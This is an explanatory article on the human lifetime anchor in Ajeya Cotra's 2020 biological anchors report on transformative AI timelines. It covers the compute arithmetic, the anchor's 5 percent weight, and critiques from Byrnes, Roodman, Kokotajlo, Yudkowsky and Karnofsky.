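# The human lifetime anchor in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

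## How the report turned a human childhood into a training budget

The human lifetime anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world economy. It starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and about age 32. It is one of six estimates drawn from biology in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), and Cotra gave it a weight of about 5 percent. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from advanced AI and wanted to know how soon such AI might arrive.

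The report was never officially published. Cotra recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she worked on it from about May 2019 to July 2020. After an internal review, she posted it to the web forum LessWrong on September 18, 2020. In her covering note, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the text might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and she asked readers not to share its charts on social media. She later told Daniel Filan in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she left it a draft because she was burned out on the project and because some people she respected feared that a polished version would spread and encourage more investment in AI capabilities.

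Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as software with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She measured that impact by economic growth. The world economy doubles about every 25 years, and with TAI it would double every two and a half. This could happen in several ways, such as through many specialized programs. Cotra focused on a single trained model that people could copy and put to work everywhere, and she estimated when a developer could afford the computation to train it.

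Before Cotra's report, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had estimated how much computing power would match a brain, then projected when hardware of that power would become available. Forecasts in this tradition tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts underestimated the computation needed for training. A computer fast enough to run a mind still needs the right program, and in machine learning developers find that program by training, which means running the model an enormous number of times.

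The report measures computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, and training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Because these totals are so large, Cotra writes them in powers of ten, where 1e24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. She compares them in orders of magnitude (OOM), each a factor of ten.

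### The six anchors

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked to the closest thing to a precedent, the computation that went into producing a human mind. Several ways of counting it are reasonable, and each gives a biological anchor, a quantity from biology used as the starting point for an estimate of training compute.

The lifetime anchor directly counts the computation in one brain as it grows up, and the evolution anchor directly counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. For evolution, Cotra took a nematode worm as the average ancestor and estimated about 1e25 FLOP per second for 1e16 seconds, or 1e41 FLOP in total.

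The neural network and genome anchors go by way of the size of the model. Cotra supposed a model somewhat more demanding than the brain, at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a human gets through in one second, which for a model that reads text is three or four words. She then multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

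The number of data points grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The subjective seconds per data point are the effective horizon length, meaning how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. This takes almost no time when the model predicts the next word, but may take ten minutes when it plays StarCraft and the only feedback is who won. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for a transformative model, so she split the neural network anchor into short, medium and long horizons. The genome anchor also has a long horizon, but it has only about 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte in the human genome, compared with about 3e14 for the neural network anchors.

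| Anchor | What it starts from | Median training compute in 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain, birth to age 32 | ~1e28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale model, ~32 seconds per data point | ~1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, genome-sized parameter count | ~3e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale model, ~9 hours per data point | ~3e34 FLOP | 30% |
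| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale model, ~1 year per data point | ~1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | ~1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement larger than any anchor | no estimate | 10% |

All the medians assume the algorithms and model designs of 2020. They span 13 orders of magnitude, and the lifetime anchor sits at the bottom, with the smallest weight as well as the smallest requirement. Cotra's reasons for that weight include sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, since machine learning systems had needed far more experience than people do. (The research group Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary, gives 15 percent for the short horizon and 20 for the long, the reverse of Cotra's own text.)

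### From birth to age 32

The calculation for the lifetime anchor begins with the brain's computing speed. Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith had studied this and summarized his findings in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. He consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that, more likely than not, 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software.

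Carlsmith most trusted the method of counting signals across synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has roughly 1e11 neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. He estimated that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 1e13 and 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, with a midpoint of 1e15 on a logarithmic scale. He thought that the neurons' own processing and the changes involved in learning would plausibly fit within the same range.

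Other methods gave wider ranges. Scaling up from computer models of the retina, for example, produced estimates from 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s, depending on the model. Carlsmith put the chance that doing what the brain does takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent, and he described the science as very far from settled. He was also estimating how much compute would be enough, not necessarily the minimum. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build a bridge but not the fewest that would work.

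The other input is time. A billion seconds is a little under 32 years, and Cotra took this as roughly how long an intelligent person needs to get from infancy to peak productivity. (Starting the clock at conception, she notes, would make no material difference.) The anchor is then a single multiplication:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, took about 1e23 FLOP to train and was the largest training run of 2019. By this count, a human upbringing involves only about ten times as much computation. However, this total is as uncertain as the estimate of the brain's speed. If the brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s, the total is 1e22 FLOP, less than AlphaStar used, and if it runs at 1e17 FLOP/s, the total is 1e26 FLOP. Cotra therefore multiplied her whole probability distribution for the brain's speed by a billion seconds, not just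 its central value.

Cotra explained to Filan that a training budget near this figure would be enough only if researchers worked out the equivalent of a baby's learning procedure and wrote it down. They would not need to write down anything an adult knows, because the model would learn it quickly.

### The factor of 1,000 and the cut

Even assuming a lifetime is the right thing to measure, Cotra did not expect 1e24 FLOP to be enough with 2020 methods. She multiplied the anchor by a second distribution, which represents how much more computation a machine would need than a child. Its median is a factor of 1,000, or 3 OOM, which she says she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Its standard deviation is about 5 OOM, and it is skewed right, so it extends further above the median than below it.

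Multiplying 1e24 by 1,000 gives a median of about 1e27 FLOP. If the lifetime anchor is the right one, there is an even chance that researchers could train a transformative model with at most 1,000 times the computation a growing brain performs. If that much is not enough, the requirement could be much larger.

The curve is so wide that it extends down to amounts of computation that companies had already used. Cotra therefore set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP, the AlphaStar level, to about zero, and left everything above 1e27 FLOP unchanged. Between the two she interpolated log-linearly, so the unadjusted anchor of 1e24 FLOP keeps a quarter of its original probability, 1e25 keeps half, and 1e26 keeps three quarters.

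Cotra applied the same cut to all six distributions. It removed about 30 percent of the probability from the lifetime anchor, about 10 percent from the short-horizon anchor, and less than 5 percent from each of the others. She then rescaled the remaining probability to sum to one, and gave the lifetime anchor less weight because it had lost so much.

The cut also explains why the report gives two medians, 1e27 and 1e28 FLOP. Cotra states that the cut raises the median from the first to the second. It removes 30 percent of the probability, all from below the old median, so the new median falls at what used to be the 65th percentile.

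### From FLOP to dollars and dates

Cotra converted computation into money at about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a rate she called optimistic even for a well-optimized training run in 2020. At that rate, the 1e24 FLOP of the bare anchor would cost $10 million. The factor of 1,000 raises the cost to $10 billion, and the cut raises it to $100 billion. The same rate puts AlphaStar's training run at $1 million, which agrees with her estimate of its cost.

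To turn the 2020 requirements into dates, Cotra projected three trends. One was algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In Part 4 of the report she assumed that the requirement under the lifetime anchor halves every 3.5 years, with room for at most 2 OOM of improvement, which takes the median from 1e28 FLOP in 2020 to 1e26 by 2100. That was the slowest rate among the six. The others halve every two or three years and have between 2 and 5 OOM of room. (The same gain can go on the other side of the ledger, as effective compute: training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since a base year.)

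Cotra had little evidence for these rates. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but cannot yet do so for a transformative task. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reprints the passage and identifies the assumed pace, which proved far too slow, as the forecast's main error. Cotra told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" for the ceilings on improvement.

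The other two trends determine what a developer can afford. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI, until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run starts at about $1 billion in 2025 and levels off at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest country, or about $1 trillion. Cotra told Filan that spending doubles every two and a half years and reaches that ceiling around 2050, while Epoch AI gives a doubling time of two years.

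Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar is the largest affordable training run in a given year. For each anchor, the model then gives the probability that the requirement in that year is no larger than this. Cotra multiplied each probability by the anchor's weight and added the results:

P(affordable by year *t*) = Σ (weight of anchor) × P(requirement in *t* ≤ largest affordable run in *t*)

The report lowers the 10 percent it assigns to "none of these" to 3 percent by 2100 and divides the difference among the anchors in proportion to their weights.

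A rough hand calculation, ignoring the gradual flattening of the trends, shows how little the lifetime anchor contributes. In 2028, a budget of $2.3 billion at about 9e17 FLOP per dollar buys 2e27 FLOP. By then, eight years of algorithmic progress have lowered the anchor's median requirement from 1e28 to the same 2e27 FLOP. The lifetime anchor alone therefore gives even odds that a transformative model is affordable by about 2028. At a weight of 5 percent, it adds about 2.5 percentage points to the total probability.

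The date near 2050 comes from the larger weights. By then $1 trillion buys about 4e32 FLOP, which exceeds the reduced median requirements of the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors. These four carry 65 percent of the weight, and each contributes more than half of its share. The long-horizon and evolution anchors, whose medians are still around 1e34 and 3e36 FLOP, add little, so the sum is close to one half.

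Cotra's full model reaches a 50 percent probability in 2052 according to Epoch AI, or in 2053 according to the figure she gave Filan. She rounded this to 2050. The model reaches 10 percent in 2031 and about 78 percent by 2100. Cotra later restated her overall estimate from when she posted the draft as a probability of roughly 15 percent by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

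## Why the anchor received a weight of five percent, and the objections

Cotra set the 5 percent weight by judgment and gave her reasons in two places in Part 3 of the report. In one she explained why a machine would need about 1,000 times the computation of a growing brain, and in the other why she doubted that a human lifetime was the right thing to measure. Some of the same evidence appears in both places, so she may have counted it twice.

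### How many lifetimes of experience a model needs

Cotra's reason both times was that machine learning systems need far more data than people do. She compared three systems with a human lifetime of a billion seconds. By her count, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes of experience, the Dota 2 video game system OpenAI Five on 200, and AlphaStar on 10,000. None was transformative, and she did not expect a transformative model to need much less data.

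The GPT-3 figure comes from reading speed. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens, each a word or part of a word. Cotra's total implies a rate of about three tokens per second:

300 billion tokens ÷ 3 tokens per second = 100 billion seconds = 100 lifetimes

Suppose a model performs 1e15 FLOP per second of experience, as the brain does, but needs 100 lifetimes instead of one. Its training then takes 1e26 FLOP, or 1e28 if it needs 10,000 lifetimes, as AlphaStar did. Cotra's factor of 1,000 gives 1e27, in the middle of this range, although she did not derive it this way.

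These ratios depend heavily on what counts as experience. Nobody reads without a pause from birth to age 32, and a child learns from much more than words. Rough figures for GPT-3 show how much the choice matters:

| Measure of experience | Person by age 32 | GPT-3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, nonstop | 1e9 seconds | 1e11 seconds | GPT-3 had 100 times more |
| Language, three hours a day | ~1.3e8 seconds | 1e11 seconds | GPT-3 had 800 times more |
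| Moments of a tenth of a second, against tokens | 1e10 | 3e11 | GPT-3 had 30 times more |
| Raw data, with the eyes sending ~1e7 bits per second | 1e16 bits | ~5e12 bits | The person had 2,000 times more |

A count of raw bits overstates how much a person has to learn from, because most of what the eyes send at one moment repeats the moment before. But a count of words leaves out what a child learns by looking at and handling things, which later helps her understand the words. GPT-3 also had roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and larger networks tend to need fewer examples to reach a given level of skill, so some of the human advantage may come from size.

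What the learner is supposed to learn also matters. In *Is GPT-3 already sample-efficient?* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the question to other forum users. The discussion separated remembering a fact after seeing it once, which GPT-3 could arguably do, from learning a new skill, which seemed to take it many more examples. To test a case in between, one respondent proposed planting invented facts in a model's training data, for example that creatures called Ixlthubs live in water, and then checking whether the model inferred that they cannot survive on land.

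Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, questioned whether existing systems were the right comparison in the first place. He made four assumptions for the sake of argument:

- Human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm.
- This algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and not just another network design.
- People are capable of understanding it, but nobody does yet.
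- Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI, before anyone gets there by another route.

Byrnes wrote that he did not "exactly believe" these assumptions, and he offered no evidence for them. If they hold, GPT-3's need for data does not predict how much data future systems will need, because a machine that runs the brain's learning algorithm should need about as much data as a brain.

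Even without Byrnes's assumptions, there is a problem with using data inefficiency both to adjust the anchor and to lower its weight. The factor of 1,000 already allows for a model that needs 1,000 lifetimes of data. GPT-3's 100 lifetimes and AlphaStar's 10,000 are roughly what we would expect if the adjusted anchor were right, so they are a poor reason to give it a low weight.

Cotra's better evidence is that larger models need more data. GPT-3 needed 100 lifetimes of data at about a thousandth of the brain's size. Her short-horizon anchor, at 1e31 FLOP in total and 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, works out to a million lifetimes. If that trend holds, the factor of 1,000 allows far too few lifetimes for a brain-sized model, which is a legitimate reason for a low weight.

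### What evolution had already done

Cotra also suggested that evolution gave babies expectations about faces, the structure of language, the edges of objects and how physical things behave. Even if developers could easily give a model the same expectations, they might need trial and error to find out how, or the model might need extra early training to catch up. She counted this as another reason to expect a machine to need more computation than a child.

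The head start could also mean that a lifetime is only the last part of a much longer training run. The genome limits how much evolution can have passed on directly, because it is far too small to contain a setting for each of the brain's synapses. But it could still contain a very good learning procedure, which evolution went through an enormous number of lifetimes to find.

Roodman (2021), in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, built this into a model with two stages. Within one lifetime, a learner adjusts its parameters. Across many lifetimes, evolution adjusts the hyperparameters, which in machine learning are the settings that developers choose before training starts, such as the size of a network and how quickly it learns. Each step in the search for better hyperparameters takes a whole training run, so in the simplest case:

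total FLOP = (FLOP per lifetime) × (number of lifetimes)

On this view, Cotra's factor of 1,000 would allow 1,000 full attempts at training a machine. Byrnes thought one or two might be enough, along with many smaller experiments. He believed OpenAI had trained the full-sized GPT-3 only once, after working out its settings on smaller models. He added that developers could sometimes repair a partly trained model instead of starting again.

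### Whether a machine should cost more than a brain

Cotra's neural network anchors already assume a model that uses ten times as much computation per second as the brain, and she argued that the gap should be larger for training. A model that does ten times as much computation per second usually has about ten times as many parameters and therefore needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes about 100 times as much computation.

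She also compared human technology with its natural counterparts. Paul Christiano, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, had briefly looked into this and found that the human versions typically use 1 to 3 OOM more energy to run and cost 3 to 5 OOM more to manufacture. Cotra thought the brain's FLOP/s resembled a running cost and the FLOP of a whole lifetime resembled a manufacturing cost, which suggested a penalty at the higher end.

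Byrnes replied that an estimate in FLOP already includes the penalty for using human technology. In his example, a computer performing 1e15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, assuming 5e9 FLOP per joule, a figure he later said might be too optimistic. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the computer is already 4 OOM less efficient. Adding another 3 OOM because artifacts are generally worse than organisms would raise the estimate to 200 megawatts, which Byrnes considered double-counting.

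Byrnes is right about the hardware, because converting the brain's computation into FLOP, and FLOP into dollars, already accounts for how inefficient chips are. But it doesn't account for an inefficient learning algorithm, which can need many more operations than the brain to learn the same thing. Byrnes can leave this out because he assumes that the machine runs the brain's own algorithm. Cotra was asking about the algorithms that researchers had in 2020, so she still needed a penalty for them.

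Byrnes went further and argued that, after a few years of optimization, a machine should need far less computation than the brain estimate, because simulating neurons that carry out an algorithm takes more work than running the algorithm directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take vastly longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He also imagined a circuit of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around a loop. A programmer could replace it with one line of code that computes a sine wave. Chips are perhaps 7 OOM faster than neurons, so they can also use step-by-step methods that would be too slow for a brain.

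This fits Carlsmith's caution that his figure was not a minimum. Nobody knows how much computation a programmer could save, because that depends on an algorithm nobody has seen. Carlsmith's estimate already leaves out most of a neuron's biology, so there may be less to save than the calculator example suggests.

### Why no company had done it

Cotra called the behavior of AI companies major evidence against the anchor. Even with the factor of 1,000, the anchor implied a large probability that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough to train a transformative model. Many companies could afford that, and none had built such a model.

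Cotra extended the argument to markets in general. If transformative AI were this cheap, investors must have badly underpriced AI companies and everything those companies needed for research. The economic value AI adds each year would also have to jump from hundreds of billions to hundreds of trillions of dollars in a very short time. World economic growth would go from about 3 percent a year to 30 percent without passing through the levels in between. Cotra did not think markets are always efficient or technology always advances smoothly, but she expected more signs of such a change if it were near.

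Byrnes answered that companies cannot use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. Cheap computation does not help them if they do not know what to compute, and share prices reflect only what investors know.

Cotra's definitions partly weaken this reply. She estimated what training would require with 2020 methods and about two to five years of work on designing the model. An algorithm that took 15 years to discover would count as later algorithmic progress rather than reduce the 2020 requirement, and she modeled that progress as a gradual improvement of at most 2 OOM for this anchor. Her model therefore had no good way to represent a sudden discovery that reduces training compute by a factor of thousands. Byrnes acknowledged that Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected his assumptions.

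The market evidence also had less effect on the weight than Cotra's wording suggests. She described it as "almost a factor of ~2 update" against the anchor, and a factor of 2 would require cutting the anchor's probability in half. The actual cut left 70 percent of it in place, which makes the lifetime anchor less likely by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, compared with an anchor that lost nothing.

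Working backward from 5 percent, a factor of 1.4 implies that the anchor would have had a weight of about 7 percent without the market evidence. With a factor of 2, it would have had about 10 percent. Either way, most of Cotra's skepticism came from elsewhere. (She was right to use the market evidence both to reshape the distribution and to lower the weight. When evidence rules out the cheap versions of a hypothesis, only the expensive versions remain, and the hypothesis as a whole becomes less likely.)

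### Two ways the anchor could be right

Cotra described what would have to happen for a training run near the lifetime anchor to work. The route she found most plausible was a small model that learns from very short tasks. It would run at 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, at most a thousandth of the brain's speed, with a similar number of parameters. Each data point would take 1 to 10 seconds of experience. With 1e12 parameters and about one data point per parameter, the total comes to:

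1e12 FLOP per second × 1 to 10 seconds × 1e12 data points = 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP

Cotra considered a model this small quite unlikely to be enough, because its design would have to be much more efficient than the one natural selection produced for the brain. She also thought the short tasks were somewhat unlikely to be enough. Evolution selected for abilities that bring benefits over years, such as learning a new skill, and a model might need equally long tasks to acquire them.

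The other route was to train a large model, with around 1e15 parameters, on much less data than the trends predict it would need. Researchers would have to achieve this for at least one transformative task within about two to five years. Cotra knew of no plausible way to improve data efficiency so much so quickly.

Given these routes, the anchor would gain support if models trained mostly on short tasks turned out to be good at long ones, since the medium- and long-horizon anchors require so much compute because of their long training tasks. Steady improvement on short tasks would not be enough, because it is also consistent with Cotra's other anchors.

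Byrnes's scenario resembles the large-model route without the time limit. He concluded that, once researchers understand the brain's algorithm, training a transformative model from scratch could plausibly (with a probability of more than about 25 percent) cost less than $10 million. At Cotra's 2020 prices, $10 million buys the 1e24 FLOP of the bare anchor, so his conclusion requires either cheaper computation or an algorithm that uses less computation than the brain estimate. He also thought 30 years of experience was more than necessary, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults.

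Byrnes considered it plausible that industrial-scale training would follow within ten years of the discovery. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to GPT-2, a 2019 language model. He guessed that a new algorithm would need only three to six years, because much of the hardware and expertise would carry over. AlphaStar's training run used 1e23 FLOP in 14 days, so a run ten times as large would take 140 days at the same rate.

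That estimate assumes that developers can split the work across many chips as well as they did for AlphaStar. Byrnes cited a comparison suggesting that the supercomputers of 2015 could not move data between processors quickly enough to simulate a brain even in real time, so one training run would take decades. Most connections in the brain are short, so he expected them to stay within a single chip. He roughly calculated that traffic between chips would be about three orders of magnitude lower than the comparison implied.

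His 25 percent applies only if all four of his assumptions are true, and he did not estimate how likely that is, so it is not a proposed weight for the lifetime anchor. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that all four were true, for example, would get only about 5 percentage points from his scenario.

### Whether 5 percent is too low

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo defended one human brain over one human lifetime as a reasonable anchor. Kokotajlo saw the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency as almost no evidence that transformative AI is far off, though many people expect it to be for those reasons. Evolution tends to produce complex and efficient designs even where a simple, inefficient one would work nearly as well for human purposes. Early airplanes, for example, could fly even though they were far simpler than birds.

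This weakens one reason for dismissing the anchor but does not show that the anchor is right, and Kokotajlo described his evidence for it as weak. His argument is also compatible with Cotra's factor of 1,000, since a simple and inefficient design might well need more computation than the brain.

A cruder calculation also gives a higher weight. Suppose there is an 85 percent probability that the requirement lies between 1e24 FLOP and the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP, spread evenly over those 17 orders of magnitude. Each gets 5 percent, so the five from 1e24 to 1e29 FLOP, around the adjusted lifetime anchor, get 25 percent. Cotra's own total for this range is also higher than 5 percent, because the lower end of the short-horizon anchor overlaps with it. But spreading the probability evenly ignores what is known about how models learn, and Cotra's argument about data requirements is a reason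 to put less of it at the low end.

Roodman objected to using weights at all. The anchors all estimate the same number, and their assumptions contradict one another. If they were separate measurements of that number, the correct way to combine them would be to multiply their distributions, which favors values that none of them rules out. Cotra instead took a weighted average, which makes sense if the anchors are rival hypotheses, of which at most one is right, as she presented them. The lifetime anchor's low weight then means that it is probably the wrong hypothesis, not that it is an imprecise measurement.

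By 2022 some readers of the report had reduced or dropped the advance update against the anchor. They argued that with newer language models such as Google's PaLM, which could pick up a task from a few examples, a better training method might already be enough to get much more out of the same data and computation. Others were less impressed by this ability because bees can also learn from a few examples.

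## Yudkowsky's case against forecasting from biology, and Karnofsky's reply

In December 2021, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the report's whole method, arguing that no biological quantity can be used to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, replied later that month. They debated all six anchors and said little about the human lifetime anchor in particular, but several of their arguments affect it differently from the others.

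### Moravec's forecast as a warning

Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue in which he debates past forecasters, beginning with Moravec. In a 1988 book, Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second. From the growth of computing, he predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI around then. The AI did not arrive, although, as Scott Alexander points out in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his review of the dispute, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 and Moravec's figure for the brain is only two orders of magnitude below Carlsmith's.

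The lifetime anchor adds training compute, which Cotra thought forecasts like Moravec's had underestimated, but that alone would not have corrected his forecast. With his estimate of the brain's computing power, a lifetime comes to only 1e22 FLOP, less than it took to train AlphaStar.

Yudkowsky considered Moravec's omission of training part of a larger mistake. In 1988 researchers could train neural networks only about three layers deep, and a typical AI program, such as a chess engine, needed little or no training, so Moravec could not have known that enormous training runs would become normal. The larger mistake was to assume that a certain amount of computation would produce a certain ability, whatever methods people had. Later forecasters replaced the brain's speed with the computation done by all of evolution, or with the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. Yudkowsky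 thought they were still making Moravec's assumption, and the same criticism applies to the lifetime anchor, which counts the computation a brain does during childhood.

Karnofsky disagreed that Moravec's forecast was a failure. His own median for transformative AI was around 2060, and Yudkowsky seemed to expect it sooner. He argued that Moravec, who in 1988 predicted 2010, or 2020 allowing for an error of three orders of magnitude, was closer to either date than the many people who thought they could ignore the idea. This is a fair defense of Moravec's judgment, but it does not show that his brain estimate made the forecast good.

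Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's forecast fit Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. When Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, the rule matched them poorly until he removed all predictions later than 2100. The median forecast was then 25 years ahead. The lifetime anchor doesn't fit the rule, because by itself it gives even odds of an affordable transformative model about eight years after the report. Any tendency toward 30 years must have come from the other anchors and their weights.

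### Why computation and not watts

Yudkowsky's central argument was that brains and AI systems use resources in different ways. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People can see that this comparison is useless because they know how neurons and chips use electricity. He thought a comparison in FLOP looks better only because people don't know how brains or future AI systems turn computation into intelligence.

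His example also works for a childhood:

20 watts × 1e9 seconds = 2e10 joules

That is about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. At Byrnes's assumed 5e9 FLOP per joule, that much energy would power 1e20 FLOP, so a lifetime anchor based on energy would be 10,000 times lower than the one based on FLOP. A forecaster needs a reason from outside biology to prefer one anchor to the other.

Karnofsky argued that computation was a better basis for a forecast than electricity use. AI systems had steadily improved as they used more computation, he wrote. They had begun to succeed at vision and speech, and they seemed to have insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of computation. He would have been interested in a forecast based on watts if the same had been true of electricity.

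However, much of his evidence is about model size, meaning how much computation a model performs each second. It supports the neural network anchors better than the bare lifetime anchor, which also assumes that a machine needs no more experience than a person.

Like Byrnes, Yudkowsky believed that a skilled enough designer could build a mind that uses less computation than the brain, partly because chips are much faster than neurons. A fast machine that works one step at a time can imitate a slow one that does many things at once, but not the reverse. Karnofsky would not bet on software becoming more than 100 times as efficient as the brain in the coming decades. A hundredfold gain would reduce the computation for a human lifetime from 1e24 FLOP to 1e22.

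### How much depends on what researchers know

Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation they need given that knowledge. He says forecasters can graph only the available computation.

Cotra's model treats better methods as a gradual fall in the computation required. Yudkowsky tested this idea on the past. If the requirement halves every two to three years, it fell by a factor of about 50 between 2006 and 2021. Researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021. He considered this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. The winning entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, since its makers had no good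 way to put more computation into one. Cotra's assumption for the lifetime anchor, a halving every 3.5 years, is even less plausible by this test, because it gives a factor of only about 20 over the same period.

Alexander collected the best replies, which came from readers on LessWrong. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labor by only a few, and that new methods often appear because researchers finally have enough computation to try them. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether anyone could make an early chatbot like Eliza compete with GPT-3 by giving it more computation. Mark Xu answered that each method improves with more computation only up to a point. Below that point, a newer method may save only a modest amount of computation. Its main benefit is that it keeps improving after the older method stops.

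Computer chess gives some support to both sides. Christiano reported that modern software would have cut the computing cost of winning the 1995 world championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of more than 1,000. But the old programs could not reach 2015 standards just by using more computation.

Kosoy concluded from Xu's answer that if researchers quickly find the best method for whatever computation they have, they should match biology by the time they have as much computation as biology uses. For the lifetime anchor, this would make the 1e24 FLOP of a childhood an upper bound. Kosoy herself found it suspicious that one smooth relation between computation and performance would hold across very different methods. Charlie Steiner added that advances in software could change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude and be much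 harder to predict. Alexander doubted that 1e24 FLOP would be enough because it was barely more than GPT-3's training had taken, which was much the same reason Cotra gave.

### Between one brain and all of evolution

Yudkowsky argued both that the report was uninformative and that its dates were too late. In the dialogue, his fictional Open Philanthropy objects that an estimate cannot be both meaningless and predictably too high. He concedes that this is partly fair and separates the two claims. He thinks that biology provides very little information about the date, and that his own view of AI, which does not rely on biology, implies an earlier date than the report's.

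For people who insisted on using biology anyway, Yudkowsky suggested a range from the computation needed to rerun evolution down to that of a single brain. With the knowledge of 1960, rerunning evolution might have been the least computationally demanding way to produce a mind on an unlimited computer, at about 1e43 operations. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, had since reduced this by ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries should move the requirement toward the lower end.

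Alexander describes the lower end as a human childhood. Yudkowsky named the compute needed to run one brain, which is a rate, so a lifetime is the natural way to turn it into a total for training. On that reading, the requirement had already fallen from 1e43 to 1e33 FLOP and had another 9 orders of magnitude to fall before it reached the bare lifetime anchor. Yudkowsky advised against trying to predict how fast it would fall. He also didn't think one brain was the limit, since he believed that with enough knowledge people could build AI on a home computer from 1995.

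This is the part of his argument most favorable to the lifetime anchor, and Cotra's model captures only some of it. Her model includes both ends of the range, and every anchor's requirement falls over time, but the weights on the anchors hardly change. The lifetime anchor's weight rises from 5 percent to about 5.4 percent by 2100, as Cotra redistributes part of the weight on "none of these." If discoveries make machine learning more like a child's learning, the lifetime anchor's weight should rise much more.

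### Bounds and the 5 percent weight

Karnofsky's main reply was that the report sets bounds on the date of transformative AI rather than pinpointing it. He argued that by the time developers can afford to train a transformative model by brute force, someone will probably have built one by that method or a cheaper one. The argument therefore does not depend on transformative AI coming from 2020 methods, and if researchers find a better method, transformative AI will arrive sooner.

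Yudkowsky had anticipated this in his dialogue. He pointed out that brute force gives an upper bound only if it would work, and he suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He also objected to using a figure that is predictably too high as the median of a distribution.

Karnofsky thought that something not too different from GPT would probably work after decades of further innovation. On using the bound as a median, he quoted Cotra's report, in which she agreed that cheaper methods might make her estimates too conservative but expected obstacles such as data collection, robustness testing and regulation to cause delays. She judged that the two effects roughly canceled out and treated the result as a central estimate.

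That compromise does not justify a low weight on the lifetime anchor. Testing and regulation can delay a transformative model, which is a reason to forecast later dates, but they do not increase the FLOP needed to train it.

The bounding argument does not justify a low weight either. If developers use the cheapest method that works, then:

FLOP required = the smallest total among all methods that work

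A new method can lower the amount of compute needed for training but never raise it, so the 5 percent probability Cotra gave the lifetime anchor is a minimum. Suppose that in the 95 percent of cases she assigned to other hypotheses, there is a 10 percent chance that someone finds a method that needs as little compute as the lifetime anchor. The probability that this much compute is enough then rises from 5 percent to 14.5 percent.

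Cotra could answer that she had already counted such surprises, because she meant each anchor to cover unknown methods of similar difficulty. In that case 5 percent is her best guess, based on her evidence about data requirements and companies rather than on the bounding argument. She reported that some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would have put more weight on some of the anchors that require less compute.

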